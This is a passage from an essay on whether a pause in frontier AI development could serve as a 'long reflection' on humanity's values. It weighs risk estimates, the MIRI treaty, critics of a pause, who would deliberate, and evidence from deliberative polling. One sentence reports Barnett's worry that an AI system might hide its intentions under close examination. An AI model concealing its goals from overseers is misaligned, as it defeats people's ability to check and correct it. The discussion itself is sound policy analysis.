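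If a pause removed all the AI risk and changed nothing else, the remaining risk would be about 8.7% per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 63% chance of completing a reflection of five centuries, up from 40% with AI risk included, and about one chance in 9,000 of completing one of 10,000 years. A 90% chance of getting through five centuries requires a risk of about 2% per century, and even a perfect AI pause would leave more than four times that. Ord's numbers are rough guesses, but a pause would amount to existential security only if they were far too high.

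By the same numbers, a short pause carries much less risk. A risk of 8.7% per century is about 0.09% per year, or 0.2% over two years and 1.8% over twenty. People could reasonably accept that risk in exchange for a safer transition to advanced AI.

A pause might also make some of the other risks worse. Bostrom points out that it would prolong the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI systems and from causes unrelated to AI, some of which more advanced AI could help to reduce. He cites a 2021 model by Binder that compares this accumulating background risk with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In that model, waiting another year is worthwhile if the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds that year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.09% per year and the chance of a safe launch is 90%, another year has to raise that chance by only about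 0.08 percentage points. Long delays can therefore be sensible without existential security if safety research keeps making progress.

Ord also asks that risk *stay* low, and a pause on training becomes less protective as AI methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty that deals with this problem. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt that could last decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

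The number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control, inspectors would have to lower the minimum size of the clusters they monitor at the same rate. After four years, the minimum would fall from 16 chips to a fifth of one chip, roughly the power of an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on training methods as well, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea.

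Even then, the safety would depend on two governments continuing to want it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty, a state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the other parties could try to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. The suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse, but none requires the world to have dealt with nuclear weapons or pandemics. A pause could therefore end as its designers intend and still leave humanity well short of existential security.

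### Stocker's problem with the order of decisions

Perhaps people could use a pause to deal with the other risks and then begin reflecting. But in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker doubts that humanity can reach existential security without first making some of the choices the reflection is supposed to examine.

Stocker's main example is nuclear war. People understand the technology fairly well, and the danger comes mostly from politics. He thinks eliminating it would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to live under a global government is the sort of question people should think about before they commit to it. He expects political change to raise the same problem for pandemics and AI. MacAskill's suggestion that intellectually enhanced people might take part in the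 reflection also has this problem, because whether to enhance people is one of the questions they would be considering.

Early choices could also bias later judgements. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and Stocker asks whether the philosophers of the long reflection would defend their own society just as blindly. If a world government had given them peace and time to think, they might find it hard to conclude that world government was a mistake. He accepts that people may be able to repair some early mistakes, such as environmental damage, but doubts that they could reverse human enhancement or certain political reforms.

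Ord answers that one small lock-in, a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe, can prevent much larger ones. He also guesses that the world would be safer with the "bare minimum" of binding international rules than with a single world state, which could turn totalitarian or permanently fix bad values. Arel is more enthusiastic about lock-in and suggests that there may be a short window in which to lock in both existential security and a good process of reflection.

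Ord's answer is fairly convincing on nuclear war. Stocker is replying mainly to MacAskill's phrase about risks of "basically zero". Ord sets a less demanding standard, and he puts the existential risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000 this century. At that level of risk, the world could live with separate nuclear states for several centuries. Engineered pandemics are harder for Ord's answer to deal with, because his estimate for them alone exceeds 2% per century and a small group might be able to cause one. Rules strict enough to stop every such group might not be minimal.

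The MIRI treaty shows how this problem applies to a pause. Its Executive Council would initially, and perhaps permanently, consist of the United States and China. It would act only by unanimous agreement, so either government could block any fundamental change to the rules. That is a significant choice about how the world is governed, and people in other countries might reject it after reflection. The right to withdraw from the treaty reduces how much of the political order it locks in, but also makes its protection from AI less lasting.

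### Would a pause prevent irreversible steps?

A pause would do better at preventing irreversible steps, because building superintelligence may be the largest of them and would probably bring several others much sooner. In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said that if people succeed in building aligned superintelligence, he expects developments including a solution to ageing, advanced nanotechnology, space colonisation and the ability to upload human minds into machines, potentially within years or decades. Ord wants people to think through several of these steps first, and a pause would probably give them more time to do so.

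A pause would not prevent all such steps. A laboratory could still edit the genes of human embryos, and a government could still try to alter the climate. Enhancing human intelligence, which some supporters of a pause want to do during it, would be another such step.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes how irreversible change can happen without any large step. People make many small local choices, which are often correlated because people share expectations and desires and respond to what others do. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive, even if possible in principle. The spread of the car fits his description. Millions of people bought cars, and towns gradually moved their shops, homes and workplaces to suit them, without anyone having to decide whether all of society should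 depend on cars.

Hanson thinks that preventing such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics would. He says it would deserve the name "world government". He also worries that people would get used to a static world, and that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

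MichaelA's reply that society needs to stop only potential mistakes that are major and irreversible doesn't address Hanson's main point. An official who reviewed every car purchase in 1910 would not have found one worth stopping. Reviewing actions one at a time will miss changes that matter only in combination, and reviewing actions together will require power over a great many ordinary decisions.

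Hanson's argument counts much less against an AI pause than against a long reflection. He allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to get a bit more time for especially important choices, and a pause on frontier AI could be such a case. A pause would not need a world government to stop every kind of social change, but most of that change would continue.

### What if today's AI keeps spreading?

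Much of the change during a pause would come from AI itself. Irving told Reed that there is a massive "product overhang", meaning that people have only begun to learn what existing models can do for them. He expects that even if all training of new models stopped for ten years, people would keep getting better at using the current ones, which would produce an enormous wave of economic growth. He concedes that stronger models would bring larger benefits, but he would give up the extra benefits to get more time for safety work.

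Irving sees the overhang as a reason not to fear the economic effects of a pause, but it could also lead society to commit itself before it has reflected. During ten years of adoption, firms might reorganise around AI labour, schools might stop teaching skills that AI can replace, and governments might come to depend on automated surveillance. Most of these changes would result from decisions that looked small at the time. By the end, people might still be free to decide whether to build superintelligence, but it might no longer be practical to give up the AI they already had.

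Existing models could also become more useful without further training. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose notes that most pause proposals leave out computer hardware. If the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, a given budget would buy 16 times as much computation after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. A company could use it to let a model draft many answers, compare them and check its own work. Belrose made this argument when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited OpenAI's o-series, which uses extra computation when answering, as an early sign that AI progress might come to depend less on large training runs.

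Their treaty would slow this route by restricting research on more efficient chips. But it would deliberately let people keep using current AI, and MIRI lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the narrow applications that could continue. A stricter policy could limit deployment too, as Barnett and Scher propose for frontier systems. That would protect more choices, but it would deprive people of more benefits and require officials to supervise more of ordinary life, which is closer to what Hanson fears.

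### Enough time

The pauses usually discussed are all far shorter than the proposed lengths of a long reflection. The table compares three possible pauses with Ord's low estimate, taken here as five centuries, and with MacAskill's 10,000 years. It also shows how long three moral reforms took in Britain.

| Period | Length | Share of five centuries | Share of 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 0.5 years | 0.1% | 0.005% |
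| Two-year pause | 2 years | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| From the Wolfenden Report to the legalisation of sex between men in England and Wales, 1957–1967 | 10 years | 2% | 0.1% |
| Twenty-year pause | 20 years | 4% | 0.2% |
| British campaign against slavery, 1787–1833 | 46 years | 9.2% | 0.46% |
| From the first mass petition for women's suffrage to equal voting rights, 1866–1928 | 62 years | 12.4% | 0.62% |

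The campaign against slavery gives some idea of what people can do in each period. In May 1787, a small committee formed in London to end the slave trade. Six months later, its members were still gathering evidence from ports such as Bristol and Liverpool. After two years, William Wilberforce had just given his first major speech in the House of Commons against the trade. The House rejected his bill in 1791. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, after twenty years. It did not pass the act to end slavery in most of the empire until 1833, and many freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

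So campaigners got a moral question onto the political agenda in two years and won a major partial reform in twenty. That is a reason not to dismiss a pause as too short for any moral progress. But the campaigners of 1787 already knew that slavery was wrong. Quakers in Pennsylvania had protested against it in 1688, and counted from then, the process took 145 years. A long reflection is also supposed to find errors that hardly anyone recognises yet, and we can't tell how long that takes from the date a campaign began.

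These comparisons are also limited to three reforms that succeeded, because a table of this kind can't include campaigns that never reached an end. On the other hand, planters' influence in Parliament and war with France caused much of the delay over slavery. A society that had already agreed to act on good moral arguments might move faster, but nobody has found a way for a pause to create such a society.

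A long reflection would have to share the pause with other work. Scher and colleagues warn that five years might not be enough to solve alignment, and they expect leaders to want years or longer for other problems such as concentrated power, misuse and mass unemployment. Philosophers could work alongside alignment researchers, since they are mostly different people. But politicians and the public have limited attention, and they would probably give it first to the problems that made them stop AI development.

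Stocker considers whether technology could make the long reflection short. On one estimate, all the human brains that have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴², a million times as many, every second. If moral inquiry were just a matter of computation, such a machine might finish it in days. Stocker doubts that philosophy works this way, and he notes that humanity could make irreversible mistakes while building the machine. A frontier pause would in any case rule out this approach while it lasted. People could use today's AI to help them think, but they could not count on far more capable systems to fit several centuries of thought into two years.

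### Could a pause become indefinite?

Supporters of a long reflection might hope that a pause would last much longer than planned. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize thinks this is possible but would be bad. In 2023, he gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date.

Barnett sees three ways this could happen. Governments might legislate an indefinite ban from the start. They might keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a complete phase-out. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it, even if it remained legal.

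He expects governments to extend the ban by default because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so a government that demanded proof might have to wait for decades or even centuries. Waiting could also make resuming more frightening. If chips and algorithms had improved in the meantime, developers might make a sudden leap once the ban ended, which would give governments a reason to extend it again.

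Barnett worries that a brief pause might become permanent, whatever its supporters intended, because demands that seem absurd now could become mainstream as AI advances. He uses the long reflection as part of his evidence, citing Ord's proposal, MacAskill's million years and Bostrom's old calculation to show that influential people already have arguments for waiting an extremely long time.

Bostrom suggests that a government might keep putting off the launch of superintelligence each time the date arrives, much as a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may keep thinking "not yet". This could happen even if every decision-maker were perfectly consistent, because if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group might have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more worried about an international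 body with wide discretion over timing.

His comparison of different kinds of pause suggests why a long one is hard to design. A leading company could stop until its rivals caught up, and that pause would end by itself, but current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer. A tightly enforced international ban could last longest, but it would also carry the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. The pauses that could give people decades to reflect are therefore also the most likely to continue after the reasons for them are gone.

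However, Barnett's definition is much weaker than permanence. A delay with no set end date that lasted eleven years would qualify, but that is far too short for a long reflection. Withdrawal could also end an indefinite pause early. Suppose one of the two leading powers had a 5% chance of leaving every three years, the interval between review conferences in the MIRI treaty. The halt would then have about a 71% chance of lasting twenty years and a one in 5,000 chance of lasting five centuries. The 5% is invented, but a ban would have to be extraordinarily stable to last as long as the reflection Ord proposes.

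If a ban did last that long, it would still need the purpose of a long reflection to be more than stagnation. It would lack that purpose if it continued because nobody could prove AI safe or because politicians were afraid to lift it.

### Enforcement and the risk of tyranny

Belrose opposes a pause for two reasons. She thinks governments are very unlikely to agree on an effective global pause, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. She has put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if efforts to establish a global pause succeed, compared with a 1% to 2% risk from a technical failure to align AI.

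Her argument depends on enforcement getting harder over time. As chips became cheaper and smaller, more people could train powerful systems in secret. Countries inside the agreement might also be tempted to attack countries outside it before the outsiders' research advanced too far. Barnett similarly compares AI to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate because a country gains so much by becoming one. He expects the rewards for breaking an AI ban to be far greater. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, and he fears that the distrust and corruption it produced would remain after the pause ended.

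Supporters of a pause reply that an arms-control treaty is not a world government. One critic of Belrose pointed to nuclear weapons, which states have mostly kept from spreading without creating a global dictatorship. He asked whether she meant a new world body with its own military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. Belrose answered that she gave some probability to the ordinary treaty but thought global governance would very likely be necessary. Another commenter, replying to Barnett, thought people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause rather than accept totalitarianism to preserve it. If so, a pause is more likely to fail than to lead to totalitarianism.

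Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse some parts of their treaty, such as centralised computing and the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course is much more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest limiting abuse through multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency. The treaty would also not affect most personal computing, since a cluster at its monitoring limit would cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices.

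The enforcement powers are still considerable. MIRI describes a sequence that starts with measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans and can end in targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. States would have to exhaust the alternatives first, except in emergencies, and the Executive Council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. But the Council acts by unanimous agreement, so it is hard to see how it could condemn an attack by one of its two initial members.

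The risk of tyranny depends a great deal on how long the pause lasts. For a few years, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and a small number of chip factories. Over many decades, the pause would have to stop nearly all progress in algorithms and chips, or inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would not be morally desirable, and they are unsure whether it would be possible. Their treaty makes this monitoring unnecessary only as long as its research restrictions work. A reflection lasting centuries would need those restrictions to work in every country throughout, even though a few people with ordinary computers might eventually be able to do the restricted research.

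## Who would do the reflecting?

Writers on the long reflection usually say that "we" would do the reflecting. In a 2019 talk in London, Ord explained that he means humanity, including the last 10,000 generations and all those still to come. He said that people mostly ask ethical questions as individuals, sometimes as members of a nation, and more recently on behalf of everyone alive, but he asks what humanity as a whole should do.

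### Humanity as one agent

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he imagines humanity thinking "as a group agent". His three phases are the plan he thinks such an agent would follow. But he also said people often shouldn't take this perspective, because disagreements between people and what anyone can change at the margin matter too.

A person who thinks before acting also makes the decision and lives with the result. In a pause under the MIRI treaty, these roles would be split among different groups. Philosophers might supply many of the arguments, two governments would have the main say over when to resume, and the result would affect eight billion people and their descendants. Ord's device shows what a sensible plan would look like, but it gives nobody the authority to speak for humanity, to decide, or to bind others.

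In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) asks what a civilisation would need to count as an agent. A group can do things that no member could do alone, such as navigate a naval vessel. He borrows philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of a "plural subject", a group whose members jointly commit to an action or belief and all know that they have. Markets do not fit this definition well, because prices can produce a good result that no trader intended. By the same reasoning, a chip shortage that stopped all frontier training would not be a decision by humanity. A treaty would come closer, though it would show only that governments had committed themselves.

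Sandberg accepts that humanity may not yet coordinate well enough to count as one civilisation, but thinks it could later. He doesn't require members to join by explicit agreement, since nobody chooses whether to belong to humanity. Membership without agreement may be enough for humanity to act as one agent, but it is a poor basis for claiming that its members have consented.

A reader commenting on MacAskill's *Viatopia* at Forethought wrote more bluntly that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, "we" would already have had it. On Ord's account, this is too pessimistic. He says that moral philosophers, novelists and other public intellectuals have already started the conversation, and that few people fight over it because nobody can yet carry out the conclusions. He expects the fight to come later, but a pause might bring it forward because people would be reflecting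 on a decision they actually faced.

MacAskill has considered a way to avoid making one decision for everyone. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, he imagined giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good, but he wasn't sure the shares would be enforceable, and he worried that many owners would miss the correct moral view if there is one. The scheme would not help with a pause, because people can't each have their own policy on superintelligence. If one group builds it, everyone is exposed to the result.

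### Must everyone take part?

One reader asked how MacAskill's picture of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years would involve people who have no interest in such questions. Michael Aird (MichaelA) replied that neither he nor Ord thought everyone should work on them. He guessed that MacAskill might mean the ten billion people best suited to the work, out of a population of 20 billion or more. Or MacAskill might mean that many of the ten billion would contribute indirectly, for instance by keeping the economy moving.

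Aird's answer is sensible, since compulsory moral philosophy would be unpleasant and probably useless. But a voluntary reflection would attract people who like reflecting. In *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger warns that they might come to believe that others disagree only because they haven't thought enough. They could then lose sympathy for those people's values while sincerely believing they were acting for everyone. For example, a farmer might want to keep a piece of land because his family has always farmed it, and have no further argument to offer. A panel that respects only values backed by good arguments might discard his.

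The blogger also questions Ord's comparison with the Renaissance. Most people had no part in the Renaissance, and nobody asked them whether they wanted its results.

Ord's partial answer is to look for the future that best reconciles the remaining perspectives when reason can't settle a dispute. The farmer's view would then count if it was still among them, which would depend on who had taken part up to that point.

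### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp ask who Ord's "we" refers to. They were working at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge when they published the first version in 2021. They argue that a small and unrepresentative group has defined the field's central problem.

Cremer and Kemp call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do now. They think each belief is uncommon. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90% were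 men. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a disproportionate share of its money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be right.

How long a pause could reasonably last depends partly on how existential risk is defined. Bostrom's early definition covers any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. On that definition, a pause that stopped technology from ever maturing would be a catastrophe, even if people lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years. Somebody with different values might call the same future a success. If the people reflecting adopted Bostrom's definition at the start, they would be assuming an answer to part of the question they were supposed to consider.

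Cremer and Kemp share Stocker's doubts about Ord's order of events, and add that people can't tell whether they have reached existential security until they know which futures would count as a loss. They grant that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter, but think that beyond that, decisions about safety often require a choice between values. For example, they point out that Ord considers AI the largest risk, yet *The Precipice* recommends research on aligned AI and does not recommend a moratorium or citizen surveys. They would let scientists study what could kill people, but keep that work separate from the question of which futures are worth which risks, which they think needs collective deliberation.

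Cremer announced the paper in a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*. One reader replied that the paper tried to cover too much and asserted points it should have argued for. The reader also complained that it ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process.

Other critics defended minorities in general by pointing out that most people once held abhorrent views about slavery and women, and that the few reformers who disagreed were right. They also argued that people who care about the far future are bound to be over-represented in the field that studies it, as other people are in fields that matter to them. A defender of the paper answered that Jeremy Bentham, one of those reformers, argued for reducing his own privileges, whereas billionaires fund the view that Cremer and Kemp criticise. The critics' replies are convincing about research, since a small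 group may study whatever it likes, but less so about a reflection whose conclusions are supposed to guide everybody.

Cremer's post raises a separate doubt about independence. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared losing donors' money. MacAskill replied that he would be excited to fund such criticism, and several grantmakers said they would not hold it against anyone. So researchers may censor themselves even when their donors are open-minded.

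### Four candidates

The table gives rough judgements of four groups that could lead a reflection during a pause.

| Candidate | Competence | Legitimacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers and other experts | High on arguments, uncertain on final judgements | Low, since nobody elects them | Varies with who pays them |
| Governments | High on law and enforcement, lower on ethics | Fairly high at home where elections are free, low abroad | Low, because of voters, lobbies and rival states |
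| AI companies | High on the technology | Very low | Very low on when a pause should end |
| Randomly selected citizens | Modest at first, better with time and good briefing | Potentially high, but unfamiliar to most people | High for members, lower for organisers |

Philosophers have practice in following long arguments and finding the bad steps. In his 2019 talk, Ord gave moral philosophy a central role. He also wanted science, engineering, economics and political theory, because people need to know which futures are feasible and how to reach them. But he said that moral philosophers have mostly studied how to avoid wrong actions and bad outcomes, and have studied very good futures much less. The main objection to relying on experts is that they disagree. If fewer than a quarter of philosophers are consequentialists, whoever appoints a panel of philosophers can largely determine its verdict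 by choosing its members.

Of the candidates, only governments can make a pause binding, and elected ones have some consent from the people they bind. But each government serves its own citizens. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that Britain has about 1% of the world's people. A British government that counts only benefits to Britons will therefore undervalue a reduction in existential risk by a factor of about 100, even ignoring future generations. He thinks this has happened with climate change, where countries have spent decades telling each other to go first.

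AI companies understand frontier AI systems best, and they already make choices about values whenever they decide how a model should behave. They can also consult people quickly. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a set of principles and then trained a model on them. During a pause, companies would also have skilled staff with time to spare. But they would lose money for as long as the pause lasted, so they could hardly be impartial about when it should end. Another reader of *Viatopia* was concerned that most visions of a future with advanced AI seem to come from the leaders of the top AI companies.

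A citizens' assembly works more like a jury. Organisers draw people by lottery so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, question them, discuss the matter in small groups over several days and then vote on recommendations. They have no seat or company to protect, and they are much more representative than any panel of philosophers. Researchers have measured how such discussions change people's opinions, but even an excellent discussion wouldn't give the members authority over anyone else. The organisers also keep a good deal of power, because they write the question and choose the experts. For example, an assembly asked "how AI can best serve humanity" can't easily conclude that nobody should build it.

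The most defensible arrangement would probably combine these groups. Experts would set out the arguments, citizens would weigh them, and governments would decide in public whether to accept the result. Companies would supply information but have no vote. Ireland did something similar on abortion. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended a change in the law in 2017, and the government put the constitutional question to a referendum in 2018, leaving the final decision to voters. The world has no equivalent of that referendum, so a global assembly would depend on governments that could ignore it.

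### How many people could take part?

A two-year pause would limit how many people could take part. Suppose organisers wanted to give 1% of the world's roughly 6 billion adults four days of deliberation each. That is 60 million people in 730 days, or about 82,000 new participants every day. Since each person stays for four days, about 329,000 people would be in session at once. If they met in groups of twelve with one facilitator each, the organisers would need about 27,000 facilitators every day, working in hundreds of languages.

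At an assumed $100 per person per day for pay, travel, interpreters and rooms, the programme would cost $24 billion, or about $12 billion a year. That is more than three times the regular budget of the United Nations, but rich countries could afford it. Recruiting and training the facilitators would be harder. Organisers would have to start about 329,000 new people a day in a six-month pause, compared with about 8,200 a day over twenty years. Any months spent recruiting and training would raise the daily number for the rest of the pause.

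Organisers could find out what a representative group would think by asking a random sample of 1,000 adults instead of 60 million people. The sample's answer is usually within about three percentage points of the whole population's, provided that most of those invited agree to come. About 45 members of a global assembly that size would be American. The United States and China together would have fewer than 250 seats, whereas under the MIRI treaty they might permanently hold every seat on the Executive Council.

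The larger programme would instead serve to build public acceptance. People are more likely to accept a hard decision if they, or somebody they know, have helped to think it through, although 99% of adults would still not have taken part.

### People and animals who can't take part

Future people have the most at stake in a long reflection, but no lottery can select them. Giving them votes in proportion to their numbers would not work either. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still come to exist if humanity stays on Earth, so the eight billion people alive now would have less than one vote in a million. The living would therefore have to choose a smaller weight for future people.

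The usual solution is to appoint a representative for future people. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, but Ord said in 2020 that the office had no binding power and, as far as he knew, spent no time on risks to humanity as a whole. He applauded a proposal to create a similar office for the whole United Kingdom, but couldn't tell whether such an office is a first step towards stronger representation or a token that lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem. Even a stronger office depends on the support of current politicians. Hungary's parliament elected a more powerful commissioner in 2008 and abolished the separate office within four years.

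Another method is to ask ordinary participants to play the part of future people. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060. This is cheap and needs no new office, but the participants still have today's values. A long reflection is supposed to question those values, and that is the task it most needs help with and the one this method is weakest at.

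Animals exist now, and scientists can learn much about their interests from their behaviour, for example from how hard a hen will work to reach a nest. Britain has an Animal Sentience Committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animal welfare when making policy. Ministers must reply to Parliament, but they don't have to change the policy. A reflection could give such a body the right to present evidence and demand an answer. Humans would still decide how much a hen's interests count against a farmer's.

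Deciding how to include possible digital minds is harder still. Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests, and a system's own statements are weak evidence because its developers can train it to claim or deny having them. Votes for AI systems would also be easy to abuse, since anyone with enough computers could make a million copies of a program and outvote a city. In a cautious reflection, people might appoint human advocates for digital minds without giving the systems votes, and avoid creating large numbers of digital minds until they understood the question better. A frontier pause would only partly limit those numbers, since companies could keep running copies of existing models.

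In all these cases the authority unavoidably comes from living adults, but they can limit their own power to some extent. A legislature could require a supermajority for any decision that an advocate for future people formally opposes. Ord suggests a similar requirement for options that might be irreversible.

### International bodies in late 2026

Several international bodies already discuss AI, and a pause could start with them. The UN General Assembly created two in August 2025, a scientific panel and a "global dialogue" on how to govern AI. The table compares them with three other efforts.

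| Body or process | Members | Mandate | Are values on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN) | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years | A yearly summary of evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without policy prescriptions; military uses excluded | Only indirectly |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN) | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | Yearly discussion of international cooperation, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Partly; ethical and cultural effects are among many topics |
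| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries and several international organisations | Review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | UNESCO's member states | Non-binding standards for national policy | Yes, as an agreed list that includes human dignity and diversity |
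| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world | Recommendations on the climate crisis for the UN climate summit in Glasgow | Yes, but about climate |

None of these efforts was set up to ask what humanity should ultimately value. UNESCO's recommendation comes closest in subject, but it gives governments a list of values to apply and was not designed as a continuing inquiry into whether the list is right. The scientific panel could report on how AI might affect people's values, but it could not easily recommend which values to keep, because its reports must not prescribe policy.

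The Global Assembly is the closest precedent in form. Its members came from many countries and included people who rarely have a say in international negotiations, but no government had to act on their recommendations. No worldwide citizens' assembly appears to have official authority over AI. The UN General Assembly could create one and attach it to the Global Dialogue at little cost. Even four days for 1,000 people at $1,000 each per day would cost $4 million.

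Political support would be harder to find. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against the appointments and objected to a UN role in governing AI. A serious frontier pause would need American agreement more than any other country's, and the United States has already opposed a much weaker body than a global reflection would require.

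## Does organised reflection change people's values or bring them together?

Choosing the right people to deliberate would achieve little if deliberating didn't change their views. Organised discussion can teach people facts, change their opinions about policies, or change their basic values, meaning what they care about for its own sake. These changes are easy to confuse. For example, a parent who learns at a meeting that some glasses can record all day may then want her daughter's school to ban them. She has learned a fact and changed a policy opinion, but she may have cared about privacy all along. Her values would change if she came to think that strangers' privacy matters as much as her family's.

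A long reflection is mainly about values, but most studies of deliberation measure knowledge and policy opinions. Questionnaires can capture these fairly well, but it is much harder to tell from them whether someone has a new value or has only applied an old one to new information.

### America in One Room

The best evidence comes from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. It works much like a citizens' assembly, with a random sample of the public, balanced briefing materials, panels of experts and discussion in small groups. But participants answer the same questionnaire in private before and after the event, rather than voting or trying to agree on a recommendation.

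*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a large deliberative poll held in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. The organisers recruited 526 registered voters, 523 of whom completed the event, and a control group of 844 who only answered the questionnaires. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

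The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who had an opinion leaned towards their party's end. The table gives average ratings for five of the 26. The gaps are calculated from unrounded ratings.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
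|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

These are very large changes for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for the newborn bond fell from 62% to 21%. The parties came significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, compared with the control group. That count includes the trade agreement, which both ended up favouring. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a 0 to 100 scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans'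 rating of Democrats from 20 to 35.

The parties rarely met in the middle, however. On refugees, Democrats moved further from the centre, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved more in the same direction. Deliberation also did much less to bring the parties together on the other 21 proposals, where they had started less far apart. They moved significantly closer on only five of these.

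It is unclear how much of this was a change in values. Democrats who turned against expensive programmes talked about the national debt and how well a single minimum wage would suit different regions. Those concerns are mostly about what a policy would do. Immigration is a better candidate for a change in values, because participants described relatives and acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and opinion became more sympathetic to immigrants generally. But the ratings would look the same whether some Republicans had started to give more weight to the interests of foreigners or had already cared about them and learned more about their circumstances.

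Most of the changes did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the event, participants had moved much of the way back to their original scores, and the remaining effect appeared to disappear when compared with the control group. A later event in the same series, on democratic reform, had a longer-lasting effect on at least one question. Republican support for letting people register to vote online rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend and was still 38% three months later.

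In October 2020, a year after the Dallas event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a lasting increase in political engagement. If they are right, deliberation affected how people behaved as citizens more than which policies they supported, and it may not have changed their values at all.

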